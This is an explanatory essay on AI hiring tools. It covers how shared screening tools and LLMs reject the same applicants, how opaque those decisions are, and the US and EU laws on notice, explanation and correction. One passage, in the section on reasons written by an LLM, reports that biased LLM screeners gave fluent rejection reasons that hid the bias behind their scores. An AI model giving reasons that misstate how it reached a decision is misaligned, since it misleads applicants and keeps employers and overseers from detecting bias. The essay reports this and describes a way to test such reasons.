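Suppose that 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and that each employer's screening wrongly rejects half of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a particular person is

(1/2)^5 = 1/32 ≈ 3%,

so about 31 people get nowhere. If the employers share a tool that makes the same error every time, 500 people get nowhere. Each employer rejects 500 people in both cases, so the average rejection rate is identical, and nobody could tell the two situations apart from one employer's records.

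*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed a measure of this effect, which it calls outcome homogenisation. The measure divides the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In the example, the result is 50% divided by 3.1%, or 16. The paper also hypothesised that homogenisation increases when tools share components, such as training data, even if the tools differ.

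### Is it wrong to exclude someone arbitrarily?

An employer that interviewed only people with purple shoelaces would be foolish, but Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that it would not wrong the people it rejected, because employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Rejecting people because of their race does wrong them, but not because the choice is arbitrary. If employers each use a different arbitrary criterion, someone rejected for wearing black shoelaces can apply elsewhere.

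If a thousand employers replace their own judgment with one tool, its quirks apply everywhere. Any tool misjudges some people, and those people then lose a large share of the opportunities open to others. Creel and Hellman argue that such a serious harm needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. They therefore object to the use of the same arbitrary rule across many employers, not to arbitrariness itself. They also find it troubling that a tool with sensible criteria can exclude the same people everywhere, though there is at least some reason for its decisions.

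The main reply is that monoculture doesn't change the number of jobs. If the five employers in the example have 100 vacancies each, 500 people get jobs whether or not the employers share a tool. With independent errors, 969 people pass at least one screening and compete for those jobs, while with a shared tool, 500 people pass all five and each gets a job. Hedden and Raghavan add that even when employers rank everyone identically, someone rejected by one can still be hired by another, because once the favourite has accepted a job, the next employer hires the runner-up.

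This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, as long as employers lower their standards until they have filled their vacancies. An employer with a fixed pass mark might leave some unfilled. The reply also barely covers how unemployment is spread over time. If the 500 jobs came up again every year, most of the 1,000 people could get some work over five years with independent errors, while the same 500 would be excluded throughout with an unchanging shared error.

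Hedden and Raghavan respond that a decent tool accounts for new qualifications and experience. They also point out that someone who is every employer's second choice can be left jobless every year even when employers use separate tools. Both points are fair, but neither helps the bookkeeper, because the parser would garble her new qualifications too.

### What applicants gain from a shared ranking

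Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, show that a shared tool can even benefit applicants on average. In their model, an applicant has a true value v, but employers see only an estimate that contains a random error X. Employers make offers to everyone whose estimate exceeds a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. With a shared tool, a person gets a job if

v + X > P,

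where P is the cutoff. If each of m employers makes its own estimate, the person gets a job if

v + max(X₁, …, X_m) > P′.

People then have m chances of an employer overrating them, so the cutoff P′ has to be higher than P to fill the same number of jobs.

With a shared tool, anyone who clears the cutoff gets an offer from every employer they applied to and can choose their favourite. In the model, where applicants' tastes vary at random, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Sending more applications doesn't improve anyone's chances, because the score is the same everywhere. People with the time and money to apply widely therefore lose their advantage, and there is no reason to have a chatbot send hundreds of applications.

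Employers do worse with a shared tool, however. When many employers judge applicants separately, they collectively hire almost only the best people, because the highest of the employers' estimates of an applicant is a good guide to that applicant's value. This holds only if very large errors are rare. With a shared tool, one unlucky error can leave an excellent applicant without a job. Such an applicant might reasonably prefer separate tools, which make them more likely to get a job but less likely to get their first choice.

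### How a better tool can lead to worse hires

Employers may adopt a shared tool even if it leaves them all worse off. Suppose that two hospitals each want to hire one of the same three pharmacists, one of whom is outstanding. Each hospital's own recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. A commercial tool ranks her first 70% of the time, second 10% and last 20%. The hospitals hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. A hospital's chance of hiring the outstanding pharmacist depends on what both hospitals use:

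| This hospital uses | Other hospital uses its own recruiter | Other hospital uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 41% | 35% |
| The tool | 54% | 40% |

Each hospital does better with the tool, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring her, compared with 41% if both had kept their recruiters. The tool ranks her last 20% of the time, and then both hospitals miss her. With separate recruiters, the first hospital to choose misses her 50% of the time. The second then compares her with only one other person and gets it wrong 35% of the time, so both miss her 17.5% of the time.

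*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions. The losses in its examples are small, about 4% in one and 0.2% in another. Employers gain from sharing the tool if it is accurate enough. For the hospitals to gain in the earlier example, it would only have to rank the pharmacist last 15% of the time instead of 20%, and second 15% of the time instead of 10%. For some patterns of error, sharing a ranking makes no difference or helps.

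Raghavan, who co-wrote this early warning, now thinks monoculture is less of a problem than its critics believe. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, he and Hedden found that employers hired the best people when they all used the average of many separate assessments. Employers did almost as well when each used a separate tool, and worst when they all shared an ordinary one. But averaging would require paying for all the separate assessments, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

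### Repeated rejection at pymetrics

The best data on real applicants come from pymetrics, a company that assessed people by how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through the pymetrics platform between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the company's models recommended 58% of applicants for a position, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

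Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The researchers' own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also shows more repeated rejection than chance would produce. This was partly because people could play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor result could affect nearly a year of applications.

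These figures don't show that the rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Someone whom ten models reject may be unsuitable for all ten jobs. The researchers also analysed the field experiment at 108 large American companies mentioned earlier, and found no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They suggest that the excess may be specific to hiring through a single vendor. But the experiment's CVs were designed to be about equally appealing, so few applicants were weak enough for every company to reject. Real applicants vary much more, and human recruiters would probably also agree on rejecting some of them.

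Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers then considered only the models linked, through other applicants, to each person's actual applications. Among those models, people needed 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

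### Do different LLMs make the same mistakes?

Employers that use LLMs from different companies may still reject the same applicants, because the models tend to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 LLMs from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They treated the difference between an LLM's rating and a person's as the LLM's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

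The researchers then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When 20 employers used randomly chosen LLMs, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same LLM, 75% would get none. Using different LLMs therefore leaves far fewer applicants without an interview than using the same one, but far more than independent choices would. Some of the exclusion is justified, since some of the CVs were a poor fit for the job.

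Kim and colleagues also tested Peng and Garg's prediction about sending more applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to get a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same LLM. Employers made the best hires with the newest models, even though those models made similar mistakes to one another, so employers have little reason to choose an unusual LLM for variety.

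Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined where the agreement comes from. They tested ten fairly small LLMs before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The models chose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. If each model's preference were a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

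Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which is what employers want from them. A perfect set of tools would agree completely and exclude every weak candidate. But the models also shared a bias against older people. After post-training, they excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. These percentages don't show how many people LLMs would shut out of a real labour market, because losing to one particular rival is much less serious than being unable to find work.

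### Few vendors, many settings

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few organisations have the resources to build their own screening systems. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60 of America's 100 largest companies and eight of its ten largest federal agencies were using algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, by May 2023. These figures don't show how many decisions the software makes, since a customer may use it for only some of its vacancies.

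Customers can also adapt the software, as Workday has stressed in its defence against the lawsuit described above. Pymetrics trained each client's model on data from at least 50 of the client's own employees in the role. Even so, 42 models served more than one employer, and the others still produced correlated results. The models also varied in fairness. With all positions combined, pymetrics' selection rates passed the four-fifths check, but 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

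How much customisation weakens monoculture depends on what the employer changes. If five employers set different pass marks for the same score, someone with a very low score still fails all five. The parser would garble the bookkeeper's CV before any employer's settings were applied. A separate work sample would weaken monoculture more, because it gives the employer information that the others don't have.

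*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), a study of models that allocate scarce resources, supports this. In one set of tests, models trained on the same data in different orders all rejected the same 29% of qualified people. When each model used a different part of the available information, they all rejected the same 10%.

### Adding chance on purpose

Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness to decisions so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere. Suppose five employers share a tool, and each gives a full review to a randomly chosen tenth of the people it rejects. The chance that a rejected person gets no full review from any of the five falls from 100% to 0.9^5, or 59%. The employers have to draw separately, because if the vendor drew once and sent them all the result, 90% of rejected people would still get no full review anywhere.

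If the number of interviews is fixed, each person chosen at random takes the place of someone with a higher score. An employer could keep the difference in scores small by drawing only among people close to the pass mark, whom the tool can hardly tell apart. But that would not help the bookkeeper, whose score is near the bottom.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires such lotteries. A lottery is fair when people have equal claims to something, but better-qualified applicants may have a stronger claim to a job. They also argue that getting past screening does little for someone who doesn't get the job. These objections are weaker near the pass mark, where nobody knows who is better qualified. Random interviews also help an employer learn how often its tool is wrong. The bookkeeper might get an interview this way, but she still wouldn't know that her CV's layout had caused the rejections.

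## Opacity: what applicants, employers and regulators can find out

The bookkeeper could solve her problem in ten minutes by sending a single-column CV, but nobody has told her that the layout matters. Opacity, the inability to find out how a hiring decision was made, has several sources. Applicants may not know that an employer used AI, or they may know this but not what data the software had about them. The vendor may treat the way its software weighs those data as a trade secret. Even the people who built a large neural network may be unable to explain why it scored one applicant higher than another.

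Employers can be almost as badly informed as applicants. They may not know what data the hiring software they bought was trained on or where it tends to fail.

### Rejected within an hour

Gorick Ng, a career adviser at Harvard, told Axios that candidates now assume "every rejection is automated". For example, a bookkeeper who applies to a building firm at 9 p.m. and is rejected at 9:40 might conclude that AI rejected her.

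The speed suggests that nobody read her CV, but it doesn't prove that AI was involved. A simple web form can reject everyone who ticks "no" next to a required licence. Even if she knew that the firm used AI, her next step would depend on what had gone wrong:

| What happened | What she would need to see | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| The parser lost her last three jobs | The record the software made from her CV | Correct the error |
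| The vendor added a court case about another woman with the same name | The outside data and their source | Correct the error |
| The model marked her down for a career gap | The effect of the gap on her score | Contest the decision |
| The firm wanted a payroll certificate that she lacks | The requirement | Take the course, or apply elsewhere |
| The firm had already filled the job | That nobody had assessed her | Nothing, but she could stop worrying about her CV |

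A notice that the firm uses AI would give her none of these facts, though without one she might not think to ask. The most useful thing to show her is the record the software holds about her, which would reveal both the lost jobs and the stranger's court case. Printing it needn't expose trade secrets and doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

The career gap is harder to contest because she would have to know how the model used it. To argue that it works as a proxy for sex, she would also need the selection rates of many men and women, which only the employer or the vendor has.

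Published research says little about what data these systems hold. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded directly evaluates privacy.

### Explaining a score

If software adds up points for experience and certificates, the vendor can explain a score exactly by listing the points. A neural network has no such list, but the vendor can still change one fact at a time and run the application again. Suppose the bookkeeper scored 2.5 and needed 4:

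| Change to her application | New score |
|---|---|
| Payroll certificate added | 3.0 |
| Career gap filled | 3.5 |
| Same CV in one column | 4.5 |

Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It doesn't reveal how the model works, but it shows her that she missed the interview only because of the layout, and that the certificate would not have been enough to get her one.

Such explanations cover the layout only if the vendor thinks to test it, and two changes made together may have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The pass mark can also change. If a firm interviews the ten highest scorers, the tenth person's score is the pass mark. An applicant who follows the advice exactly may therefore still be rejected, because a 4 that would have been enough in March may be too low in April against stronger competition.

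There is little direct evidence on whether rejected applicants who receive explanations do better in later applications. Explanations seem most likely to help people rejected because of a mistake or a missing requirement. They will do less for a reasonable candidate who came fortieth out of 254.

### Reasons written by an LLM

An LLM can easily produce a fluent reason for every rejection, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the score. If the employer asks for the score first, the model writes a justification for a number it has already given. Asking for the reason first lets it influence the score, but parts of the CV that the reason leaves out can also influence the score. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, for example, the biased models gave reasons that showed no sign of the bias.

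An employer can check the reason an LLM gives for a score by changing the CV and scoring it again. Suppose the LLM gives a bookkeeper 3 out of 10 and writes that she lacks payroll experience. The employer adds two years of payroll work to her CV, and the score rises to 3.2. The employer then restores the original CV and deletes only the name of her women's college, and the score rises to 6. The lack of payroll experience was a plausible reason, but it affected the score much less than the college name did.

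A false reason for a rejection can be worse than none, because it might lead the bookkeeper to spend six months and a good deal of money on a payroll course when she might otherwise have tried another employer.

### What a human reviewer can put right

A person can see at once that a CV listing 20 years of experience doesn't belong to someone who has never had a job. Human review is therefore a good remedy for gross errors, provided the reviewer reads the CV itself and not only the record the software extracted from it.

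Human review is a weaker remedy for errors of judgment, because people often defer to the software, as in the experiments described earlier. A reviewer who begins with the score may look for reasons to agree with it. Having the reviewer judge the CV before seeing the score would help, though it takes longer.

Time is a constraint on reviews. If an advert attracts 254 applicants and the employer interviews ten, the other 244 could ask for a review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 41 hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. If only one in 20 asks, the reviews would take about two hours.

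The timing also matters. A reviewer who discovers the mistake after a month may find that somebody else has the job.

If an employer's reviewers have upheld all of the software's last 500 rejections, either the software is nearly perfect or nobody is really checking. The employer can find out which by slipping in 20 deliberately garbled CVs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### When disclosure drives applicants away

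Telling job seekers that an employer-matching service uses AI can discourage them from taking part. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, the Stanford working paper mentioned earlier, reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers. They were randomly assigned to learn that AI would match them with employers, to learn that people would, or to get no information about who would. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others.

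People's responses were consistent with how they expected AI to change the quality of the match, the information about them that would count, and the number of people they would compete with. These links were strongest among job seekers with backgrounds in science and technology, whom the researchers took to be more familiar with AI. The paper distinguishes a passing dislike of AI from a judgment about one's prospects, which may last longer. For example, someone who thinks AI lets an employer consider ten times as many people has a sensible reason not to apply.

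People who were told nothing participated about as often as people who expected a human. Some applicants therefore seem to take part who would have stayed out had they known about the AI, which is a good argument for telling them. But their expectations of AI may also be wrong. In the Philippine experiment, AI interviews led to more job offers, and a notice might have deterred some of the people who benefited.

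The result also gives employers a reason not to disclose that they use the software. Suppose two firms use the same software and would each get 400 applicants. If one discloses this and loses a quarter of them, it has 300 while its rival still has 400. A rule requiring both firms to disclose removes this disadvantage, but only if the authorities enforce it.

Fewer applications aren't necessarily bad, since many employers already receive more than they can read. Which applicants drop out matters more than how many. A notice that also told people what data the software uses and roughly how many people it will consider would at least let them make a more informed decision about whether to apply. The experiment compared only the source of the matching, so it didn't test whether a fuller notice would deter fewer people.

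### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was among the first laws to require audits of hiring software. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) summarises an employer's main duties: to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* adds that applicants can request an alternative, though the employer can refuse.

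The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it can reveal a disparity across thousands of people but not the bookkeeper's missing jobs.

Few employers seem to publish the audit reports and notices described in New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose audit turns out badly has an incentive to decide that its tool is exempt.

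The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies.

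The department had relied heavily on complaints, but people can't complain about software they have never heard of. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, made the same connection, noting that applicants often don't know about AI screening when employers don't disclose it. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

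### Europe's two laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected, so it would already help the bookkeeper if she applied for a job in Europe and knew whom to ask.

Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Employers may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, unless a law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards.

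Much depends on the word "solely". If a recruiter approves 244 rejections in four minutes, or about one per second, a court might well call that automated. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure applied to their data, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the claim. Both cases were about credit, but a vendor that sells match scores to employers is in a similar position to a credit-scoring company.

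The EU's AI Act places duties mainly on vendors and employers. It classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors must document and test this software, control its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent staff to oversee it and tell applicants about its use. Applicants can ask the employer to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them and the main elements of that decision.

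Most of this has not yet taken effect. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so applicants will probably have to wait for it too. Under the Act's transitional rules, systems already on the market by the starting date are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly.

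The amendment does extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps because a vendor that has never recorded anyone's ethnicity can't easily find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently.

### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government that the law was too prescriptive. The new law shifts the focus from discrimination to transparency.

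Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. Employers must tell people in advance that they use such software. After rejecting an applicant, they have 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language and explain how to ask for more information. The applicant can then find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

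If the bookkeeper applied in Colorado, she could have the missing jobs restored to her record and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not default to the software's output. But employers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to correct facts does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

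Employers often depend on vendors for this information, so the law requires vendors to tell them about a product's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Employers and vendors may withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so, which at least lets an applicant know that some information has been withheld.

Important details are not yet settled. The attorney general's office published draft rules in August and took comments until at least 26 October, according to Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It must adopt final rules by 1 January. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says the draft specifies what employers must tell rejected applicants and who is qualified to review a decision.

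Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring, under a law that also prohibits discriminatory use of AI. Another Illinois law, in force since 2020, covers video interviews that AI analyses. The employer has to explain beforehand how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and the applicant has to consent.

California's privacy law already requires larger businesses to let job applicants see and correct their personal information. From 1 January 2027, regulations from the state's privacy agency will also require these businesses to notify applicants before using software to make hiring decisions and, on request, to explain the software's logic and how its output affected the applicant. Applicants will be able to opt out of automated decisions, but employers can usually avoid offering that choice by letting applicants appeal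 to a human.

California's new rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. An employer could avoid them by having a recruiter genuinely consider each score and other relevant information before deciding. Colorado's law would still apply to that employer, because the score influenced the decision.

### Are match scores consumer reports?

A lawsuit against the hiring software company Eightfold AI seeks similar rights under a much older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. The act is best known for covering credit reports, but it also covers reports on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that companies sell for employment purposes. One member of Congress worried at the time that people would become blips in a "stolid and unthinking machine".

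Before an employer gets a report on an applicant, the FCRA requires it to tell her in a separate document and get her permission. If the employer wants to reject her because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute mistakes with the company that produced the report, which has to investigate. This order would help the bookkeeper, because she could correct her record while the job was still open.

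Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the company combines applications with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, infers characteristics that applicants never mentioned, and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a job managing responsible AI projects and got an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman says she received a copy of a report or a chance to correct it.

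The complaint uses an Eightfold engineer's public account to describe how the score works. The software compares embeddings of the CV and the job, then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the person's likely next job titles, and their similarity to successful employees. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these features. If this is accurate, much of the calculation uses features that people can understand, so Eightfold could tell an applicant quite a lot about her score, but she has no access to this information.

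Eightfold denies the allegations and told reporters that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" (quoted in the National Law Review). The case has moved to federal court, where the company asked the judge in April to dismiss it. In its July brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it is a software company that compiles no dossiers from outside sources and sells no reports. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the question as open on 1 October.

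The outcome may depend on which outside data count. If Eightfold looked up Kistler online and passed on what it found, it was acting much like a background-check company. If it analysed only what she and the employer supplied, it looks more like a maker of office software. In an intermediate case, the software uses no outside facts about Kistler but learned to score her from other employers' applicants. The federal consumer finance agency suggested in 2024 that this could be enough to bring a vendor under the FCRA, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. If a court adopted the same view, the law would cover a large part of the industry, because most hiring models learn from somebody else's data.

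The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports and skipped the required steps. They don't have to prove bias or even that their scores were wrong, so in this respect their case is simpler than *Mobley v. Workday*, which depends on showing discrimination. Damages for wilful violations are $100 to $1,000 each, so a class of a million people could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

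Even if applicants win, some might still not be entitled to a full account of their scores. Under the FCRA, a reporting company need not disclose "risk scores or predictors" when a person asks for her file. But an employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her, and that duty has no such exception, so she might see her score that way. Disputing the score would be harder, because she can't prove that she deserved a higher one the way she can prove the dates of a past job.

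### What applicants would get

The laws differ in both content and timing:

| Law | Notice | Access to data | Explanation | Correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Ten business days ahead | Types and sources only | Qualifications the tool assesses | No | Can request an alternative, but employer may refuse |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | For automated decisions | Yes | For automated decisions |
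| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | No | AI's role and main elements of the decision | No | Employer must oversee the system, but no appeal |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Before the decision and after a rejection | Yes, on request | AI's role | Facts, not scores | Where commercially reasonable |
| Illinois | Yes | No | For AI-analysed video interviews | No | No |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Logic and use of the output | Yes | Appeal or opt-out, with exceptions |
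| FCRA, if it covers match scores | Yes, and consent | Copy of the report before rejection | No | Yes | No |

The columns on access and correction matter most for the bookkeeper. New York's law, the best known of the American laws, gives her no right to correct anything.

### What employers and vendors object to

An applicant needs her own record and the main reasons for the result, and has little use for a model's code or exact weights. Vendors say that disclosure would reveal their technology, which is a fair objection to publishing the code or weights. A regulator can still examine, in confidence, whatever the applicant isn't given.

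Employers also fear that applicants will game any criteria they learn about. But an applicant who earns a payroll certificate because the employer looks for one has done what the employer wanted. Applicants can use a chatbot to satisfy a criterion based on how often the word "payroll" appears in seconds, but that criterion was a poor one to begin with. The objection to disclosure is strongest for tests with fixed questions, which lose their value once the answers circulate.

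Another complaint is the paperwork. The law firm Seyfarth warns that Colorado's draft rules may require much more compliance work than the statutes appear to. Notices should be cheap, since the software that sends a rejection can attach an explanation of the applicant's rights. Keeping records for three years, as Colorado requires, and training reviewers will cost more and will burden small employers most.

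Polenberg (2026), in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, argues that legislators should decide whether to stretch a decades-old consumer law to cover AI developers. The plaintiffs reply that Congress defined consumer reports by their contents and use, whatever technology produces them, and made no exception for AI. Polenberg's argument would be more persuasive if legislators had settled the matter, but no federal law has been written to cover these developers, and an applicant's rights depend heavily on which state's law applies.

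Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's original AI law, and the federal government joined the suit. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes their claim that requiring AI to avoid unequal treatment or effects compels speech and imposes the state's ideology. That argument fits the new law less well, since the new law mostly requires employers to state facts. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that the pending case could still delay it.

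If the Colorado law takes effect on time, applicants won't be able to sue under it and will have to rely on the attorney general to enforce it. A company that breaks the rules will normally get 60 days to fix the violation before the state takes action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time employee's time.
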